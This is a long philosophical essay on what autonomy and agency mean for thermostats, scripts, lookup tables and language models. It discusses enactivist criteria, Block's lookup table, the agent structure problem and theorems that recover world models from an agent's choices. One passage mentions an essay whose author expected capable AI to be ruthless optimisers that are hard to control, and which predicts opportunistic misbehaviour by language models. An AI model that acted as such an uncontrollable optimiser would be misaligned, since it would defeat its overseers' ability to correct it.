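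It is harder to say what makes a system the source of its interaction. Supplying the energy can't be the test, because a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and is still doing something. Statistical measures of influence also fail. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, except for a split second at the start. Barandiaran and colleagues appeal instead to modulation, meaning that the agent changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. If S is the state of the agent and E the state of the environment, then

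dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q.

The first two equations are symmetrical, since each state affects how the other changes. Q stands for the conditions on their interaction, and p for those that the agent can alter. The third equation introduces the asymmetry, because the agent's own state changes p during some period T. The diver's legs push off the rock, which changes the conditions from standing to free fall, and gravity then moves the diver. The paper admits that the modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a condition or as another variable. This is awkward because the theory was meant to make agents independent of observers.

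The third requirement, norms, explains why a tremor in Parkinson's disease isn't an action. The patient's body causes the movement, but the movement follows no norm of the patient's. When a mother warms her kitten, the warmth meets a need of the kitten's, but the kitten isn't acting because the mother is the source of the interaction. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three requirements. Unlike a planet obeying gravity, it can fail, because it falls apart if it doesn't keep finding food.

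The thermostat arguably meets the asymmetry condition, since it changes how the room gains heat. However, it doesn't qualify as an agent, because the householder chose the 20-degree target and the thermostat isn't harmed if the room freezes. The payroll script fails for the same reasons, since a breakdown harms the staff rather than the script. A look-up table could list how a bacterium would move after every possible history of sugar concentrations, and a tiny robot that followed the table would swim like the bacterium. The robot would still not be an agent unless its survival depended on how it swam.

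### Language models under the same conditions

In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the three conditions to language models. They conclude that the models lack individuality and norms of their own, and only partly meet the asymmetry condition.

People train, store and run a language model, so it doesn't produce or sustain itself. It is hard even to say whether the individual would be the text being processed, the fixed operations that transform that text, or the hardware, which is the same whether or not it is processing anything.

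On norms, Barandiaran and Almendros argue that engineers choose the measure of error that guides training, and that a bad answer puts nothing at risk for the model. They add that a model can often find mistakes in its earlier output when asked, but doesn't notice them otherwise. This second point is out of date, because a model in a loop can run the code it has written, read the error message and fix the fault without being asked. Their argument about risk is better, because the model loses nothing if it leaves the fault alone.

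The loop matters for asymmetry. A model that is called once only reacts to its prompt. Barandiaran and Almendros compare it to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his goals. Engineers add memory, planning, self-evaluation, tools and other models, which allow a model's output to shape its later input. Barandiaran and Almendros accept that this makes the model more of a source of its interactions, but they still classify language models as automata, which carry out operations without human intervention but don't define their own identity or norms. On this account, a longer or more sophisticated loop could make the model more active but could not make it autonomous.

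Rubin and colleagues reach the same conclusion about systems that keep memories between conversations and act through tools. Information circulates in such a loop, but the loop doesn't regenerate the computers, energy supply or training that make it possible.

### Goals of its own

Someone who thinks self-production is irrelevant could still deny that the payroll script is autonomous, because it only carries out the company's wishes. Several computer scientists working on systems of interacting agents defined autonomy along these lines. In *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, Cristiano Castelfranchi distinguishes executive autonomy, the ability to decide how to pursue a goal, from motivational autonomy, the ability to also decide which goals to pursue.

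An autonomous agent in Castelfranchi's sense can still work for others, but it adopts their goals only when this serves its own. A "double filter" protects its beliefs and its goals from outside influence. Paying a gardener to mow a lawn gives them a reason to adopt the employer's goal, but it can't make them believe that the lawn is blue. Others can change the gardener's goals only through what the gardener already believes and wants.

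In a 1995 paper, Luck and d'Inverno expressed a similar idea in Z, a mathematical notation for specifying software. They define an agent as an object with goals and an autonomous agent as an agent with motivations. One entity can pass a goal to another, as when a householder's wish for warmth becomes the goal of a thermostat, but the goal must originate in an entity with motivations, which *Autonomy: Variable and Generative* describes as "higher order, non-derivative sources of action". Hunger is a plausible example, since it leads an animal to form the goal of reaching a particular bush but doesn't serve any further goal that the animal has.

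By this definition, the thermostat and the payroll script are agents whose goals come from others. *Autonomy: A Nice Idea in Theory* calls traditional AI systems and most robots automatic rather than autonomous, because they aren't independent of their designers' control. A look-up table isn't autonomous either. It could list everything a motivated agent would do, but it contains only actions and has no way to generate a goal.

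A language model in a loop is a harder case. If a user asks it to fix a program, it may decide to reproduce the fault, then find the function responsible, then write a test, and it may abandon any of these plans. It has a good deal of executive autonomy, but all these goals derive from the user's request. If an engineer instead told it to do whatever it found interesting, it would produce goals that nobody had specified. It isn't obvious whether the inclinations it acquired in training would then count as motivations.

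Motivations are easy to program, which weakens this approach. Suppose a robot mower stores one number that rises as its battery drains and another that rises as the grass grows, and it always acts on the larger. It generates the goals of recharging and mowing from these numbers, which don't derive from any other goal it has. About ten lines of code therefore seem to be enough to satisfy Luck and d'Inverno's definition.

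The objection that a programmer chose those numbers is about the mower's history, not how it works. Natural selection gave dogs their hunger, and nobody thinks dogs are less autonomous for that. Perhaps the difference is that a programmer has purposes and natural selection doesn't. But then a mower that got the same two numbers from a lightning strike would be autonomous and the programmed one would not, even though they worked in exactly the same way.

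In *Founding Autonomy* (2004), Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone avoid the search for an ultimate source by treating autonomy as a relation. An agent is autonomous *from* somebody, with respect to some resource and some goal, and otherwise depends on them. The payroll script is autonomous from the company's clerks for arithmetic but depends on them for the record of hours. This is a sensible way to describe the script, but it gives no single answer to whether the script is autonomous.

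### Learning from experience

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in their textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, make autonomy depend on learning. A system lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. They describe a dung beetle that fetches a ball of dung to plug its nest. If somebody takes the ball away on the way, the beetle carries on and goes through the motions of plugging the nest. Evolution built in the assumption that the beetle still has the ball, and the beetle can't correct that assumption when it is false. Russell and Norvig still think designers should supply some initial knowledge, since a machine without any would have to act at random until it had learned something.

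Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, defends the stronger claim that nothing is an agent unless it has learned. An agent must control its actions, so the mechanism behind them must belong to it, and Räz argues that this ownership comes about through learning. His example is a simple program that defends a line against an attacker. Before each move, the attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, and the defender must move the same way to block it. At first, the program does not associate the arrows with directions to move.

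In a simple version of the learning rule, each arrow starts with a weight of 1 for moving left and 1 for moving right, so the defender picks either with probability 1/2. Each successful block adds 1 to the weight for that move in response to that arrow. After one successful move to the right in response to the right arrow, the probability of repeating it is 2/3, and after eight it is 9/10. If the attacker had used the right arrow to announce moves to the left, the defender would have learned the opposite response. So the designers don't decide how the defender responds to an arrow, and Räz describes them as giving up control while the program acquires it. They still decide that blocking counts as success. This kind of learning gives the program control over its means but not its ends, so it doesn't replace the requirement that an agent have goals of its own.

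Suppose an engineer types the weights 9 and 1 into a second defender, which has never played. The two programs then have the same structure and the same chance of making any given move in every later game. According to Räz, only the first has acquired control. This makes learning a condition on a machine's past, and nobody could test for it by watching the machine or taking it apart.

A machine's history becomes a practical problem when companies copy a trained model onto thousands of computers, because none of the copies went through the training. Räz could reply that a copy inherits the history of its original, whereas the weights the engineer typed in have no history of learning to inherit. That seems reasonable, but the copy and the typed version might have exactly the same weights.

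The criterion could instead require only that a machine be able to learn, which is a fact about its present structure. A new learning program with no experience would meet this version, but not one that requires the machine to have learned already. A trained program that no longer changes would meet only the second version.

An ordinary thermostat and the payroll script fail both versions. The script would still fail if it carried last month's overpayment into this month's calculation, because responding to the past isn't the same as learning from it. The difference between the versions matters a great deal for a look-up table, which has a separate entry for each history of observations and so can behave as if it were learning, although it never changes. If a designer filled in the table by hand, it relies entirely on the designer's knowledge. If somebody compiled it by recording a program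 that had learned, its entries depend partly on that program's experience, though not on any experience of the table's own.

Almost all of a language model's knowledge comes from data, but much of that data is text that people wrote, and it is unclear whether this counts as the model's own experience. The model's parameters usually stay fixed once it is in use, but it can adapt to examples within a conversation, and a harness can store the results of past attempts and supply them to later calls. A system made up of the model and its stored records can therefore learn from its actions, even if the model alone does not.

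This criterion conflicts with the one based on self-production. Räz says that the reader was not an agent at birth, and a bacterium whose swimming is fixed by evolution would presumably not be one either. Yet Barandiaran and his co-authors use that bacterium as their paradigm of an agent. Räz's defender has learned its moves, but they would not count it as an agent, because its existence does not depend on blocking attacks.

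### Appraising one's own desires

Frankfurt's account of personal autonomy is also structural. It requires a higher-order desire to wholeheartedly endorse the desire that moves a person to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a difficulty with the idea of "identifying" with a desire. If it means acknowledging the desire as part of oneself, an addict can do that while in the grip of the addiction. If it means approving of the desire, the requirement is too strong, because people have many traits that are truly theirs but that they don't approve of.

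A machine can easily have layers of control without having desires. A second thermostat could change the set point of the first every night, but no one would say that the pair had desires about its desires. A harness can call a language model once to write a plan and again to review the plan and perhaps reject it. This resembles Frankfurt's hierarchy more closely, because one process determines whether another leads to action. But it counts as self-appraisal in Frankfurt's sense only if the system wants something, and we can't establish that from how the calls are arranged. The payroll script and the look-up table have nothing resembling appraisal.

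Some philosophers drop the hierarchy and equate personal autonomy with abilities such as deliberating and choosing rationally. Their account is closer to a behavioural one, although it still requires the ability to reflect critically.

### Does self-production exclude too much?

Requiring self-production disqualifies almost every robot, but that isn't a decisive objection to the requirement. A theory of basic personal autonomy has to count most adults as autonomous, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, whereas there are no robots that everyone agrees are autonomous. Varela's followers can therefore reply that engineers have been misusing the word. The objection has more force when somebody needs the concept for a practical purpose, such as deciding which machines to supervise. The test can't help with that decision because it puts a thermostat in the same class as a swarm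 of armed drones.

A related complaint is that the test favours living matter. Barandiaran and colleagues reply that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. The processes that sustain each other could be patterns of activity in a brain, or social habits, which persist only while people practise them. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, observes that their three conditions don't mention being alive, and uses them to ask whether groups of people, or people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, traces agency from protocells, simple precursors of living cells, up to human autonomy. But defenders of closure disagree about its link to life, since Rubin and his co-authors treat closure as the mark that distinguishes living things from everything else.

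If living matter isn't necessary, fairly ordinary software might come close to meeting the requirements. Suppose the payroll script rents its own server and pays the rent from a small fee on each wage. If it stops working, the fees stop, and the hosting company deletes it. The script earns the rent, the rent keeps the server on, and the server runs the script, so each process depends on the others. Suppose also that the script raises its fee when its balance runs low. It would then be changing its dealings with its environment in a way that helps keep it in existence.

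In a footnote, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde require that the regulation come from the system as a whole and not from a subsystem that applies a fixed norm. That condition could exclude this script, because the rule about fees is such a subsystem. But an animal's reflex seems to be one too, and they list reflexes among the problems they haven't solved. It may be better to accept that the script has gained a little autonomy, since it now has something to lose.

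Varela's followers rely heavily on a contrast between closure and the engineer's picture of a machine as a box with inputs, outputs and feedback. *Biological Autonomy* (Raginsky, 2023) questions this contrast, pointing out that modern control theory doesn't need that picture. In the approach of the mathematician Jan Willems, a system is the set of ways in which its variables can change together, and controlling it means connecting it to another system that narrows those possibilities. An engineer can then describe a thermostat and a room without calling either one the input to the other. Raginsky thinks this approach is a better basis for modelling biological autonomy. If so, organisms may differ from machines less sharply than talk of closure suggests.

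The remaining objection, that self-production is all or nothing, doesn't apply to Bickhard's scale, which ranks systems by how much they contribute to their own persistence. A candle flame contributes a little, because its heat melts the wax and draws in the air that keep it burning. A bacterium contributes more, because it also changes what it does when conditions get worse. The payroll script contributes nothing, because nothing it does helps to keep it running.

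Barandiaran and Moreno's scale instead counts constraints, which are structures that limit what the smaller parts of a system can do. When a pan of water is heated gently from below, rolling currents may form and direct the movement of the molecules that make them up. For Barandiaran and Moreno, one such constraint is enough for self-organisation, while autonomy is an open-ended process in which a system generates more and more of its own constraints. A thermostat generates none, because a factory made its casing and wiring. A language-model agent that writes itself a list of rules and then follows it has arguably generated a constraint on its later behaviour. If so, it would score higher than the thermostat, whereas the all-or-nothing test rates them the same.

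Both scales give odd results. On Bickhard's, a candle flame probably has more autonomy than a self-driving car that relies on its owner for fuel and repairs. On the other, the score depends on how we count constraints, since a cell membrane could count as one or as millions. The scales let us compare machines that the strict test groups together, but only by how far the machines sustain or organise themselves. A machine could score highly on either while pursuing a goal somebody else chose and having learned nothing.

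## Does behaving like an agent imply being built like one?

A look-up table can copy any agent's behaviour for a limited time, yet it has almost no internal structure. This is the usual reason for doubting that a machine must be built like an agent to behave like one. If that were necessary, behavioural and structural definitions would pick out the same machines, and it would hardly matter which we used.

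### Block's machine

John McCarthy mentioned the idea in passing in 1956, and the philosopher Ned Block worked it out in detail in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block imagines a judge who exchanges typed messages with a machine for an hour and then decides whether it was a person. People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, so a very large team could in principle list them all and keep those in which one party always responds sensibly. The team would probably have to imagine a definite personality, and Block suggests his Aunt Bertha's.

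The judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can continue this way for the whole hour. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever remark it makes.

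Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is a capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says, but his example also applies to action. If a robot's sensors deliver only a finite number of different signals in a given time, as a digital camera does, the team could list every sequence of signals and store a movement for each. The robot would then act as a person would until the table ran out. Since nobody would intervene or supervise, it would satisfy Pfeifer's principle for autonomous agents, at least if writing the table doesn't count as instruction.

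It is less clear whether the programmers control this robot. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio, which also produces sensible replies. The person at the other end of a radio hears each question, but the programmers never hear the judge and influence the machine only through what they stored beforehand. So the robot isn't under remote control, but somebody has already chosen everything it does for each exact situation. Anyone who thinks that governing oneself involves making decisions will deny that the robot governs itself, but they would have to look inside it to learn that its actions were chosen in advance.

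Such tables get large very quickly. Suppose that a machine can observe only 0 or 1 at each step. There are two possible histories after one step, four after two, and 2^T after T steps, so a table that covers every history up to T steps needs

2 + 4 + ... + 2^T = 2^(T+1) − 2 entries.

A table for 20 steps has 2,097,150 entries and would fit easily on a phone. A table for 300 steps has about 4 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which physicists usually put at around 10^80. At one observation a second, the first table would last 20 seconds and the second five minutes. A table for conversation would be much larger still. Block considers an estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, which at a hundred sentences an hour gives 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations.

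Block replies that his machine only has to be logically possible, because a claim about what intelligence *is* should hold even in cases that physics rules out. This seems right as an argument against defining intelligence by behaviour. It is much weaker as an argument against using behaviour as evidence of how an actual robot works, because an actual robot can't contain a table too large to fit in the universe.

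A defender of the behavioural definition could add that a machine is intelligent only if the resources it needs don't grow exponentially with the length of the task. Block points out that this is a condition on the machine's internal processing, so adding it means giving up the purely behavioural definition. He also doubts that it would exclude every unintelligent machine. A computer could work out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body, and the work needn't grow exponentially with the length of the conversation. Block thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either. This example is less convincing than the table because the calculation simulates a brain that goes through the same steps as yours, and someone looking for beliefs or plans might find them there.

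### Who filled in the table?

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher in the theory of agents, asked in 2019 whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that such an architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search through possible outputs for one that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He argued that a giant look-up table is not a direct counterexample, because finding a table that behaves like an agent may take an agent-like process.

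Counting the possible tables supports his view. With two possible actions, there are 2^2,097,150 ways to fill in even the 20-step table, a number with more than 630,000 digits, and nearly all of those tables would act more or less at random. A short program could print them all, including some that behave very well, but somebody would still have to pick out a good one. Garrabrant therefore allows the agent-like architecture to be in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought the program to our attention.

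This makes the claim more plausible but much less useful for judging a particular machine. A digger wasp that repeats a fixed routine whenever it meets the same stimulus may have no model or goal of its own, but we could say that evolution did the searching. With Block's robot, the search leads back to the programmers. Agents did help produce the robot, but the same is true of the payroll script, and we can't conclude that the script is autonomous because its programmer was.

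John Wentworth proposed a version in 2022 that concerns the machine itself. He conjectured that a system very probably contains a world model and a search process if it robustly steers distant parts of the world into a small range of their possible states, and that this probability approaches 1 as the system gets larger or steers more powerfully. A thermostat steers a room's temperature, but not robustly, because people could defeat it by opening the windows and cutting off the gas. A machine that kept the room at 20 degrees despite their efforts would probably have to predict what they would try next.

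Some counterexamples to the claim that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure are easy to answer. A nuclear bomb reliably changes distant objects, but it scatters them into an enormous range of states. A virus can make a whole population cough without planning anything, but it stops doing so once people become immune. Natural selection is a harder case because it keeps adapting to new conditions, yet no part of it looks much like a model or a planner.

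Wentworth also wants the parts to be separate. The search process should take in a problem, return a plan, and not interact with the rest of the system in any other way. He would give no credit for a proof that a system merely behaves *as if* it had these parts.

Behaving like an agent may not imply being built like one. One critic described a program that starts with some plan and keeps adjusting it against sampled guesses about the world, without storing an overall model of the world. Given enough time, it should arrive at the same plan as a program that models the world first and then plans. The same critic suggested that the most efficient programs may keep modelling and planning separate, but nobody has proved it.

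### What a theorem would have to look like

Alex Altair calls this question the agent structure problem, and in 2024 tried to state it precisely enough to allow a proof or refutation. Solving it requires a definition of agent structure, and the working definition has three parts. A world model starts with no information about the environment and updates with each observation. A planning module finds candidate actions and uses the model to predict their outcomes. The third part is a representation of the agent's values, which the agent uses to select the outcome it prefers.

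A policy, which may or may not have this structure, has a memory, m, and its environment has a state, s. At each step the policy receives an observation, o, updates its memory, and sends out an action, a. The environment then changes its state and produces the next observation:

m_next = Φ_policy(m, o), and a = act(m_next)

s_next = Φ_env(s, a), and o_next = obs(s_next).

This exchange is itself a loop, even when the policy is a table.

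Altair next runs every policy in every environment of some large class and scores each policy on how well it has done overall by time t. The class has to be varied, because if it contained only mazes without loops, a policy that always kept to the left-hand wall would get a perfect score without any plan. Altair then discards every policy whose score falls short of the ideal by more than some amount δ.

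The surviving policies include look-up tables, since any policy that does well has a table that does the same. Altair excludes these tables by setting a maximum description length, n. A table roughly doubles in length with each extra step, while a program that works out its actions can stay the same length however long it runs. The limit can't be too strict, or it would exclude real agents as well.

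Finally, each policy gets a number for its agent structure, struct(π), which might be 0 for a table and 1 for an ideal agent. Altair hopes for a result of the form

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

for every policy π that survives, where ε shrinks towards zero as the policies run for longer and come closer to ideal performance. Someone who knew how large a machine was, how long it had run and how well it had done could then calculate the least agent structure it must have.

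This has not yet been proved, and Altair doesn't call it a conjecture because he hasn't defined several of the quantities in it, including struct. If ε is always 1, the statement is trivially true. He also accepts that there may be a class of policies that perform perfectly in the long run and have no agent structure.

A limit on length rules out large lookup tables, but a short program needn't be an agent either. If the task is to repeat the last observation, a table for 20 steps has 2,097,150 entries and an equivalent program has one line, but neither has a goal or a plan. Any proof would need to show that tricks like this one don't score well in a sufficiently varied class of environments, which is probably harder than ruling out tables.

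Block's reply about exponential growth also applies to Altair's limit on program length, because length is an internal property. Even if the theorem were proved, it would show only that behaviour and brevity together imply structure. This matters less in practice, because an observer can often tell without opening a machine that it is too small to hold the relevant table. Altair also mentions that tables can be excluded by behaviour alone, by testing the policies in additional environments for which a given table has no entries.

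Agent structure is also different from self-production, since a chess program can plan without maintaining itself. So if someone proved Altair's theorem, followers of Varela could accept it and still say it had nothing to do with autonomy.

### Recovering a world model from choices

Researchers have proved more about the world model than about the other two parts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) starts with the example of an agent that chooses between two treatments. If we know how much the agent values each outcome, we can look for the point where it switches treatments. At that point it must expect the two to be equally good, so we can set their expected values equal and solve for its estimates of what each treatment does.

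Richens, Abel and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They assume an environment with a finite number of states, where each action taken in a given state has a fixed probability of leading to each possible next state. The agent can always see which state it is in, has at least two actions, and can eventually get from any state to any other. A world model is an approximate list of these probabilities.

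The agent is a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action, without any randomness. A goal can be a sequence, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. Its depth is the number of steps in the longest sequence. The agent doesn't have to be perfect, but it must satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth n or less,

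probability of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best possible probability.

If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time.

Suppose we want to find an agent's estimate of how likely a button is to open a door. We give it the goal of pressing the button ten times and having the door open either at most r times or more than r times. The agent must commit to one of these outcomes with its first action, so it should pick the more likely one.

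If the true probability is 0.7, the chance that the door opens at most six times is 0.35, so the agent bets on more than six when r is 6. The chance that it opens at most seven times is 0.62, so the agent switches when r is 7. An observer can infer from this that the probability is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred presses the range would be only about one percentage point wide. By asking similar questions about every state and action, we could reconstruct the whole world model from the agent's choices.

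An imperfect agent may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues prove that if the true probability is P, the error in the estimate is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 7.5 percentage points for a depth of 101 and less than one point for a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore have an accurate model if it meets the bound for long enough sequences. The model can still be badly wrong about rare events, because a small absolute error may be many times larger than the event's probability.

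The theorem doesn't apply to agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs only to identify the best action, and Richens and his co-authors prove that nobody could recover the probabilities from its choices, even if it always chooses perfectly.

They also tested the method on agents they had trained in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the regret bound didn't hold. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their accuracy increased with the depth of goal the agents could handle, at about the rate the theorem suggests. The result matters because no real machine is likely to satisfy a guarantee that covers every goal.

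The result is a considerable advance on the good regulator theorem of 1970. As Richens and colleagues explain, that theorem shows that, under strong assumptions, a controller that makes its environment as predictable as possible must respond to each state in a fixed way. This is weaker than how people often summarise the theorem, which is that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. A machine that did the same thing in every state would respond to each state in a fixed way, but it is hard to see what it would be a model of.

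In earlier work, Richens and Everitt proved a similar theorem, which shows that agents need a model of what causes what to keep succeeding when the mechanisms around them change. *Math for AI safety* contrasts these agents with the thermostat, which works toward its set temperature only while those mechanisms stay fixed. If it were connected to an air conditioner instead of a boiler, it would make a cold room colder.

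### Agents that guess, and agents that can't see

Most real agents can't see everything, and many act partly at random. Cifuentes (2026) extended the theorem to both cases in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

For agents that choose at random, δ has to be less than 1/2, because an agent that tossed a coin for every choice about the door would succeed at least half as often as the best possible agent without revealing anything about what it knew. An agent that has to do better than that must favour the likelier alternative whenever the gap between the two is large enough. The observer can then still find roughly where the agent's preference switches, though with a larger error than before.

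Rather oddly, the extension to agents that can't see their surroundings holds even if every state of the world looks the same to the agent, so that it never knows where it is or whether the door has opened. This is possible because the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent that wanders about and acts at random will eventually press the button as many times as it needs to. It has to know something only at the start, when it chooses which alternative to bet on, and it may achieve its goal without ever finding out that it has.

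Cifuentes concludes that the goals in the original proof depend on knowing which of two events is more likely, and that they don't depend on moving intelligently either. He expects that the result might fail if agents had to hurry, and notes that it does fail if the goals are about what the agent observes instead of the actual state of the world. If everything looks the same to an agent, it can perfectly achieve goals about appearances without knowing anything about the world behind them.

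The same paper shows how to test a less capable agent. The observer can offer a choice between two sequences instead of a goal that covers many. For example, the observer could ask the agent to bet either that a door will open on the next try or that it will stay shut several times in a row. If the agent bets on three failures rather than one success, but on one success rather than four failures, the probability that the door opens on any one try must be between about 0.28 and 0.32.

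It is still unclear how many agents meet these conditions. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that competence at every goal is generally out of reach in a big world, and proves that good performance on a small set of goals is enough to certify part of an agent's model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) starts from average performance and shows that when agents can't see everything, doing well also requires a certain kind of memory. The structure an agent needs therefore depends on the tasks researchers test it on. These results are more modest than the claim that every general agent contains a model of its world, but they seem to better describe real machines, which have a lot of information about some things and very little about others.

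### Why a world model isn't enough

Richens and his co-authors' theorem also applies to look-up tables. They define an agent without specifying how it gets from a goal and a history to an action, so a table with an entry for every combination of goal and history would count if its entries were good enough. An observer could query the table about the door and recover the same probabilities. The "world model" is therefore a property of the function that the agent computes, and it needn't correspond to any separate part of the mechanism. Richens and his co-authors acknowledge that they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

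When only a few pieces are left in a chess game, a simple program can play perfectly by looking up each move in a database that covers every such position. The program doesn't consider what its opponent might do, because another computer did that work when it compiled the database.

The theorem also does not explain where goals come from. The person who questions the agent supplies a new goal each time, and the agent pursues it. In Castelfranchi's terms, this is executive autonomy without motivational autonomy, and an agent that competently pursued any goal anyone gave it would be completely obedient. A system can also have a world model without acting on the world. A weather simulation, for example, contains a very good model of the atmosphere but does not try to change the weather.

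The theorems connect one kind of behaviour with one part of agent structure, and they show only that the system contains information about its surroundings. If a robot could pursue a wide range of long-term goals, we would have good reason to think that it encoded a lot of knowledge about its surroundings. We would need further evidence to conclude that it planned, and the theorems give no reason to think that its goals were its own.

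### Are language models look-up tables?

Language models have made this problem less hypothetical, because some people think these models already behave like agents without being built like them. *LLMs as Giant Lookup Tables of Shallow Circuits*, an essay from March 2026, starts from a failed prediction. In 2019, its author would have expected systems as capable as those of 2026 to be ruthless optimisers that were almost impossible to control. Instead, the models seemed capable without any obvious agent structure.

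The essay suggests that a language model is a huge collection of small circuits, and that it mostly selects circuits that suit the problem instead of searching for a plan. The circuits are "shallow", meaning that only a short chain of steps has to be done in sequence. A shallow network can still do an enormous amount of arithmetic because most of it can happen at once. For instance, a circuit can add up 12,288 numbers in 14 rounds by adding them in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. Theorists often use circuits of fixed depth as a rough model of neural networks (Computational Complexity blog, 2025).

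The circuits also have to share neurons, or there wouldn't be room for them. This is possible in principle, since mathematicians have described a one-layer network that can check every pair of a thousand features, nearly half a million pairs, with far fewer neurons than pairs, as long as small errors are acceptable.

The claim about depth has some experimental support. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) examined whether later layers in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 model families build on earlier results or merely spread similar work over more layers. It found that the second half of the layers contributed much less than the first half. That fits with the circuits being shallow, though it doesn't show that they work like entries in a table.

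If the essay is right, models should tend to try one strategy after another instead of learning from the details of each failure, and any misbehaviour should be opportunistic rather than part of a larger plan. The essay reports that both predictions match what its author had seen by early 2026. It is still quite tentative, giving 55% weight to the view that language models are agents and 45% to the view that they are "stochastic parrots", which only repeat patterns from their training data.

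A language model can't be a look-up table in Block's sense. If it recognises 100,000 different tokens (words and fragments of words), there are 10^500 possible texts of just a hundred tokens, far more than any model has parameters. It must compress its responses, and the dispute is about what the compressed version looks like. *Against LLM Reductionism* argues that calling models "just" look-up tables suggests that they can only memorise, whereas there is evidence that they learn general algorithms and use representations of the world. But general algorithms can be shallow too. One critic of the essay about circuits mentioned the methods that networks learn for modular arithmetic, the kind we use to add hours on a clock, and another replied that these circuits were probably quite shallow too.

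*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) uses the phrase differently. It proposes that a model succeeds at tasks close enough to those in its training data and fails at all others, so a slight change to the rules of chess should harm a model's play more than a person's. This theory is about behaviour and could be true or false whatever the model's circuits are like. It is hard to test unless somebody specifies in advance what counts as "sufficiently similar", because any success could otherwise be attributed to an unnoticed resemblance to the training data.

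Several replies to the essay about circuits accept its description but deny that it counts against agency. People also rely on shallow heuristics most of the time, and experienced firefighters often act without consciously weighing their options. If people are still agents, then having many quick responses can't rule out agency. This seems a fair point, although the essay's author suspects that people use some general method of search when they are acting most like agents.

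Other critics focus on how the circuits combine. A single logic gate does almost nothing, but engineers can build any program from enough of them. The essay emphasises that a model must output its results one token at a time, and that each token carries only about ten bits. Critics replied that this underestimates the model's memory, because at each new token it can also use the internal results that its earlier layers produced for previous tokens.

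The essay admits that its argument is weakest for models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next, so the network's depth no longer limits how many steps can depend on each other. A model could propose a plan, predict the outcome, notice a problem and try something else, using a shallow circuit for each part. If that amounts to planning, we wouldn't find the planner by examining the network during a single step, because the plan would exist only in the text the model kept reading back.

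## What does a loop add to a program that is called once?

A language model that reads back its own reasoning is already in a loop of sorts during a single call. But if someone asks it why a payroll script failed, it can't look in the script's folder, because everything it reads after the question is text it wrote itself. To find out what is in the folder, it needs something outside the model to carry out its request and return the result.

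A loop outside the model can do this, but many loops do not. The payroll script, for example, contains a loop. If the company has 500 employees, the script reads a record of hours, calculates a wage and sends a payment 500 times in each run. Paying the first employee does not change what it reads about the second. A program can repeat its steps without ever responding to the results of its own actions.

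### Franklin and Graesser's definition

In *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* (1996), Franklin and Graesser wanted a definition that would separate agents from ordinary software. The leading textbook of the time defined an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser objected that if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting, every program is an agent.

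"Is it an Agent, or just a Program?" defines an autonomous agent as a system that is situated in an environment and part of it, and that senses and acts on that environment over time. The system acts in pursuit of its own agenda and in ways that affect what it will sense later.

An agent is situated in an environment, so whether a system is an agent depends on which environment it is in. A robot with only cameras for sensors may be an agent in a lit room but not in the dark. The environment can be simple, and it can be software. Franklin (1997), in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI*, describes a thermostat's environment by a single variable, the temperature, and gives the example of Sumpy, a program that moved around a Unix file system compressing some files and backing up others. Sumpy sensed its environment through ordinary commands, such as the one that lists a folder's contents.

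Acting takes more than causing a change. A hammer drives in a nail, but the carpenter acts. Franklin likewise says that the user of a payroll program acts, not the program that produces the cheques, but that a thermostat does act. This would exclude the payroll program without any mention of loops. However, Franklin also holds that only autonomous agents produce actions, so we would have to know whether the program was an agent before we could decide whether it acted. The 1996 paper handles the case better. It grants that a payroll program senses through its input and acts through its output, and distinguishes it from an agent on other grounds.

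An agent can meet the requirement to pursue its own agenda even if a designer supplied that agenda. Every agent needs built-in sources of motivation, which Franklin calls drives. A thermostat's only drive is to keep the temperature within a range, and Sumpy's four drives were similarly fixed in its code. This requirement is far weaker than Castelfranchi's motivational autonomy, and the payroll script arguably meets it, since somebody built the script to pay the staff.

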